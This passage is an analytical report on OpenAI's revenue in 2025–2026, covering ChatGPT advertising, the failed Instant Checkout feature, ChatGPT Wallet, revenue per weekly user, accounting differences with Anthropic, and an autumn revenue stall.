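The financial incentive remains, but its direction depends on how advertisers pay. When they pay by the view, OpenAI can earn more from longer conversations. Most campaigns are now billed by the click or aimed at purchases, so revenue depends more on whether users are close to buying something. This gives OpenAI less reason to prolong a chat and more reason to turn it towards shopping. Whatever its motive, OpenAI also created more places for ads when it removed the limit on free text chats in August.

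Evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its promises comes almost entirely from OpenAI. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In August it described the same measures as strong, but it published no numbers either time. Trust scores are also a poor test for biased answers, since people who don't notice a bias have no reason to lose trust. A more direct test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often it recommends advertisers. No outside group appears to have published such a test.

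### Instant Checkout

OpenAI has also tried to earn money from users' purchases. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans pay for a product without leaving ChatGPT. Users described what they wanted, chose from the products ChatGPT showed, pressed a Buy button, and confirmed the address and payment. The merchant received the order and handled delivery and returns.

The shopper paid nothing extra. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reports that merchants owed OpenAI an undisclosed "small fee" on each completed sale, and that OpenAI would refund it if the customer returned the product. The fee was 4% for shops that use the e-commerce software Shopify, according to The Keyword. At that rate, one $45 order would earn OpenAI as much as a year of advertising to the average non-paying user.

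Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was among the first to join, with millions of items. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow, but very few did. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, by the research firm Forrester, recounts that Shopify told Forrester there were about 30, and that The Information counted only a dozen a month later, in early March 2026.

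Sales were poor even where the feature was available. Etsy told Modern Retail that it hadn't seen a large volume (*What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026). Walmart found that shoppers were only about a third as likely to buy when they had to pay inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks reported that under 1% of people completed a purchase with the Buy button, against an industry average of 3% to 4% (*OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT*, 2026). Walmart's comparison is more informative than Shopifreaks' because it concerns one retailer's own customers.

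OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Later that month it explained the first version had not given merchants enough flexibility. Retailers had more specific complaints. Walmart's customers feared that items bought one at a time would arrive in five separate boxes. ChatGPT sometimes showed products that were out of stock, and Instant Checkout never offered the coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up that one retail executive had asked for. Many merchants also wanted customers on their own websites, where they could show them other products.

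Retailers can now build their own apps inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app connects to the customer's account and takes payment through Walmart. Lowe's, a home-improvement chain, shows its products in ChatGPT and sends people to its website to pay. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly from AI agents.

ChatGPT can still appeal to advertisers despite the failure of Instant Checkout. In a Forrester survey from December 2025, between 23% and 35% of American internet users in each generation from Gen X to Gen Z had searched for products with ChatGPT in the previous month. In a later survey of regular chatbot users, completing a purchase was the least common use, while researching products was among the most common. OpenAI earns no sales commission from people who compare products in ChatGPT and buy elsewhere, but advertisers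 want clicks from these shoppers.

### The ChatGPT wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through dots, the background agents that OpenAI includes in its more expensive plans. The user adds a card once. When an agent finds something to buy, the user checks the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains.

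The substitute has a number, an expiry date and a security code, so a shop can accept it through its existing payment system. This avoids one of the main problems with Instant Checkout, which needed merchants to sign up. OpenAI may also find it harder to collect a commission, since a shop needs no contract with the company to accept an ordinary card payment. Shops can still refuse to deal with agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to make sure they aren't blocking agents by accident, and Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that some retailers ban them.

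Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, describing the wallet as the next step after helping people find products. So far the wallet adds little income from users who don't pay for ChatGPT. OpenAI first offered it only to Pro subscribers in the United States and by early December had extended it to Plus. In Britain, where Tesco and John Lewis are among the partners, an agent can fill a basket but can't pay with the wallet.

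OpenAI hasn't published its revenue from Instant Checkout or the wallet, or the value of purchases made through either. In *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) puts AI payments at less than 1% on Black Friday, the closest available figure to a measured volume. That share covers AI payments in general, so it sets only a loose limit on ChatGPT's part, and Black Friday came two weeks after the wallet's launch, when few people could use it. At the 4% commission that Shopify merchants paid, OpenAI would have to handle $25 billion of purchases a year to earn $1 billion, the run rate its advertising reached in less than seven months.

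## Why revenue and weekly users grew at different rates

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew only slightly faster than ChatGPT's weekly users, but in 2026 it grew much faster. In January 2026, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company told investors its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September 2026.

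| Date | Annualised revenue | Weekly users | Revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | 100 million | $20 |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | 300 million | $20 |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | 800–900 million | $22–25 |
| March 2026 | $24 billion | 900 million | $27 |
| September 2026 | $50 billion | 1.2 billion | $42 |

The 2023 figure may be a little high. Around the end of that year, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* (Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo) put annualised revenue at just over $1.6 billion, which would be $16 per weekly user.

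Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI CFO* (2025) quotes Friar putting OpenAI's actual revenue for 2024 at about $4 billion, two-thirds of its run rate at the end of that year. The ratio was about the same in 2025.

Friar attributes revenue growth to computing power rather than to the number of users. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9, while revenue grew tenfold. But weekly users also grew eight- or ninefold, so three yearly figures can't show whether computing power or users mattered more. The growth in computing power is also partly a result of demand, because OpenAI buys capacity for the customers it expects.

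### Where the growth of 2026 came from

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. It then rose to $10 billion in the third. That equals $40 billion a year, which is below the $50 billion run rate because sales were still climbing in September. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that the run rate grew by roughly 70% during the third quarter, which implies about $29 billion at the end of June, or $30 per weekly user. Most of the year's rise in revenue per user therefore came in that quarter.

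Friar said in November that enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third, that consumer revenue had grown 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. Halving the $5 billion of enterprise revenue and dividing the $5 billion of consumer revenue by 1.2 gives the second quarter:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
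| Consumer | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $3.3 billion |

The total matches the reported total, and enterprise accounts for three-quarters of the increase. Enterprise must include developers' API use here, because consumer and enterprise revenue together make up the whole company's revenue and API sales are not consumer revenue.

In August, Friar told shareholders that OpenAI had "entered the year at 60-40", with consumer revenue ahead, and that enterprise revenue had since overtaken it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The timing also fits, because if enterprise was the faster-growing half of third-quarter revenue, it would have overtaken consumer revenue around the middle of the quarter. The estimated split for the second quarter, about 62% consumer, is close to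 Friar's figure for the start of the year, so the balance hardly moved before July.

*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, attributes the revenue growth to new models, steep price cuts and AI agents that automate work. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products. 杨 reports that she also said sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

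Price cuts can raise revenue if usage grows enough. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Offers AI For Chip Design, Touts Cost Advantage Over Open-Source* reports Friar as saying that an 80% cut in the price of the low-cost model Luna helped to raise its usage roughly tenfold. Ten times the usage at a fifth of the price would bring in about twice the revenue, even if ChatGPT's weekly users didn't increase. Some of that usage may have come from customers switching from OpenAI's more expensive models, in which case the company gained less overall.

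### Consumer revenue kept pace with users

Revenue per weekly user can be divided into consumer and business parts using Friar's remarks on the split, including the 75% consumer share she gave in October 2024. For the end of 2025, the table uses 850 million users and a run rate of $21.4 billion. This more exact run rate comes from a press report cited in *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue as enterprise demand surges* (Cygnus, 2026). For 2026, the table uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

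| Date | Consumer share | Consumer revenue per weekly user | Enterprise revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 75% | $15 | $5 |
| End of 2025 | 60% | $15 | $10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 50% | $17 | $17 |

Consumer revenue per weekly user has barely changed in two years, while enterprise revenue per weekly user has more than tripled. The number of weekly users therefore tracked consumer revenue fairly well, but enterprise revenue poorly. The revenue shares are rounded, and Friar may not have separated consumers from businesses the same way each time, but errors of a few percentage points would not eliminate such a large difference.

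In the third quarter, the number of payers grew by about 28%, compared with 20% for consumer revenue. Growth in business seats, rather than cheaper plans, may explain the difference, because Friar would count those seats as enterprise revenue. Suppose 14 million of the 78 million payers in June were business users, which is roughly in line with their earlier growth. If the other 64 million, the consumer subscribers, grew by 20% to 77 million, business seats would have needed to reach 23 million by the end of September to bring the total to 100 million. That is an increase of about two-thirds in a quarter when enterprise revenue doubled, so it is quite possible that the average consumer paid as much as before.

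### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the same quarter with a much smaller public audience. Its revenue was $16.96 billion, about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Its quarterly figures for the first half of the year follow from that total and the growth rates in its stock market filing:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
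| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic also sells Claude subscriptions to individuals, but most people who use a chatbot use ChatGPT. OpenAI claims a sixfold lead over its nearest rival. Even if Claude were that rival, with a sixth of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 200 million, Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue would be about $340 per weekly user, ten times OpenAI's $33.

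OpenAI and Anthropic count some sales differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

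The difference caused a lot of confusion in the autumn. In September, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills explains that this was the $50 billion figure "grossed up" for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's.

Either company's figures can be adjusted to match the other's accounting method, but the results are very different. A headline on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, said that 47% of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google, and that 16 cents of each dollar goes to these partners. If the 16 cents applies only to sales made through them, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue falls to $15.7 billion under OpenAI's method. If it applies to every dollar Anthropic earns, revenue falls to $14.2 billion. In both cases, Anthropic's revenue is still at least 1.4 times OpenAI's.

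Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue instead, in the same proportion as the run rate (from 50 to 70), gives $14 billion, close to Anthropic's $17 billion. The adjustment is probably so large because partners such as Microsoft keep most of what customers pay them for OpenAI's models. So customers may be spending almost as much on OpenAI's technology as on Anthropic's, while OpenAI receives much less of the money.

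These conversions are approximate. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that investors who tried to compare the companies on the same basis concluded they didn't have enough information. But OpenAI isn't ahead in the third quarter under any version of the calculation, despite its far larger audience.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also limited its sales through other cloud providers. Friar said Anthropic's success had shown her how powerful selling through them could be, and that she expected it to help OpenAI considerably in 2027. If she is right, OpenAI's enterprise revenue could rise again without any change in ChatGPT's weekly users.

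Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was the first time the company added less revenue than in the previous quarter. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the run rate had still reached $81 billion by the time of Anthropic's November filing, in which the company warned that growth may slow further.

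### Whether free users pay off later

OpenAI argues that today's free users will bring in money later. In her January post, Friar describes people who first used ChatGPT for homework, travel plans and household budgets, and later began using it at work. She writes that use grows deeper and more persistent as it becomes a habit, which makes revenue easier to predict. Advertising and shopping also bring in some revenue from people who never subscribe.

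The surge in sales to small businesses somewhat supports the workplace part of this argument, because in a small firm the person who uses ChatGPT at home may also choose the company's software. But new models and large price cuts came in the same quarter, and either could have caused the surge.

Anthropic's results are harder to reconcile with the argument. FutureSearch estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on AI models through APIs, compared with 31% for OpenAI. If familiarity with a free chatbot decided these purchases, OpenAI should be well ahead. Developers can compare models on their own tasks, so they have little reason to choose the one they know from home. Familiarity may matter more for office subscriptions, where employees have to be willing to use the product.

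Most use of ChatGPT is also unrelated to work, as ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'* notes. But if 28% of messages in mid-2025 were for work, that would be about 5 billion work messages a week, many of them from people whose employers had not yet bought a plan. The best test of whether this use leads to business sales would be to compare similar companies and see whether those with many employees on free accounts are more likely to buy business seats than those with few. OpenAI has the records to do this.

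Advertising provides the clearest evidence that free users are worth something, but so far it brings in only about $2 a year from each.

### Losses and the cost of free users

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, because costs grew by about $4.1 billion while revenue grew by $3.3 billion. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from roughly $2.50 the quarter before. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

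*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a larger loss for OpenAI, $13.5 billion. The larger figure may include costs such as shares given to employees, which companies usually leave out of adjusted results.

It is uncertain how much of this is spent on free users. Sacra puts the cost of inference, the computing needed to run finished models, at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. With about a billion weekly users on average, the 2026 figure is roughly $14 per user. A typical free user costs less than that, because the total includes subscribers, businesses and developers, who use the models more heavily.

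Before the holidays, ads were bringing in $2 billion a year, enough to pay for about a seventh of the projected inference bill. That would cover the inference costs of free users only if they accounted for no more than about a seventh of the bill. Their share is probably larger, because more than nine in ten weekly users are on the free version, even though many send only a few short messages to cheap models.

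But free users are not the main reason for OpenAI's losses. The projected inference bill comes to about $3.5 billion a quarter, a sixth of what the company spent in the third quarter. Even if all of it had gone on free users, and OpenAI could have dropped them without losing any revenue, the company would still have lost more than $7 billion that quarter. Most of its spending goes on other things, including training new models and paying staff.

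### The stall in the autumn

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing soon after its record quarter. In early December The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. The Journal attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending.

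In October OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). FutureSearch pointed out that nobody had said whether this goal counted partner sales in full. The December report suggests it didn't. If $50 billion was 20% below what OpenAI had expected by the end of November, it had expected about $62.5 billion, almost exactly where steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have put it. To reach the goal now, the company would have to grow 40% in one month, compared with the 20% it grew in July, during its strongest quarter.

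Despite the stall, OpenAI could still reach the roughly $35 billion of revenue it expected for 2026. It took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and three more months at a $50 billion annual rate would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. Losses are a bigger concern. Forlini cites a projection that OpenAI will use $45 billion of cash this year, more than the company had expected, and a source who said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that pace, the money would last just under three years.

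Run rates are also an unreliable measure of a business that charges by use. Landymore explains that OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of yearly income from usage, based on recent activity, so a few slow or busy weeks can change the total by billions. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. Advertising revenue doubled during the autumn, but the gain was too small to noticeably change a $50 billion total.

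OpenAI has recovered from a slow period before. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) reports that when the company faced questions in the spring about missed internal targets, Friar replied that it saw "a vertical wall of demand". Revenue grew only 18% that quarter and nearly 50% in the next.

In February, OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030, Fortune (2026) reported. Revenue would have to grow by about 68% a year from $35 billion in 2026 to reach that. If OpenAI also reaches its forecast of 2.6 billion weekly users that year, it will need about $108 a year from each user, more than two and a half times what it was earning in September.
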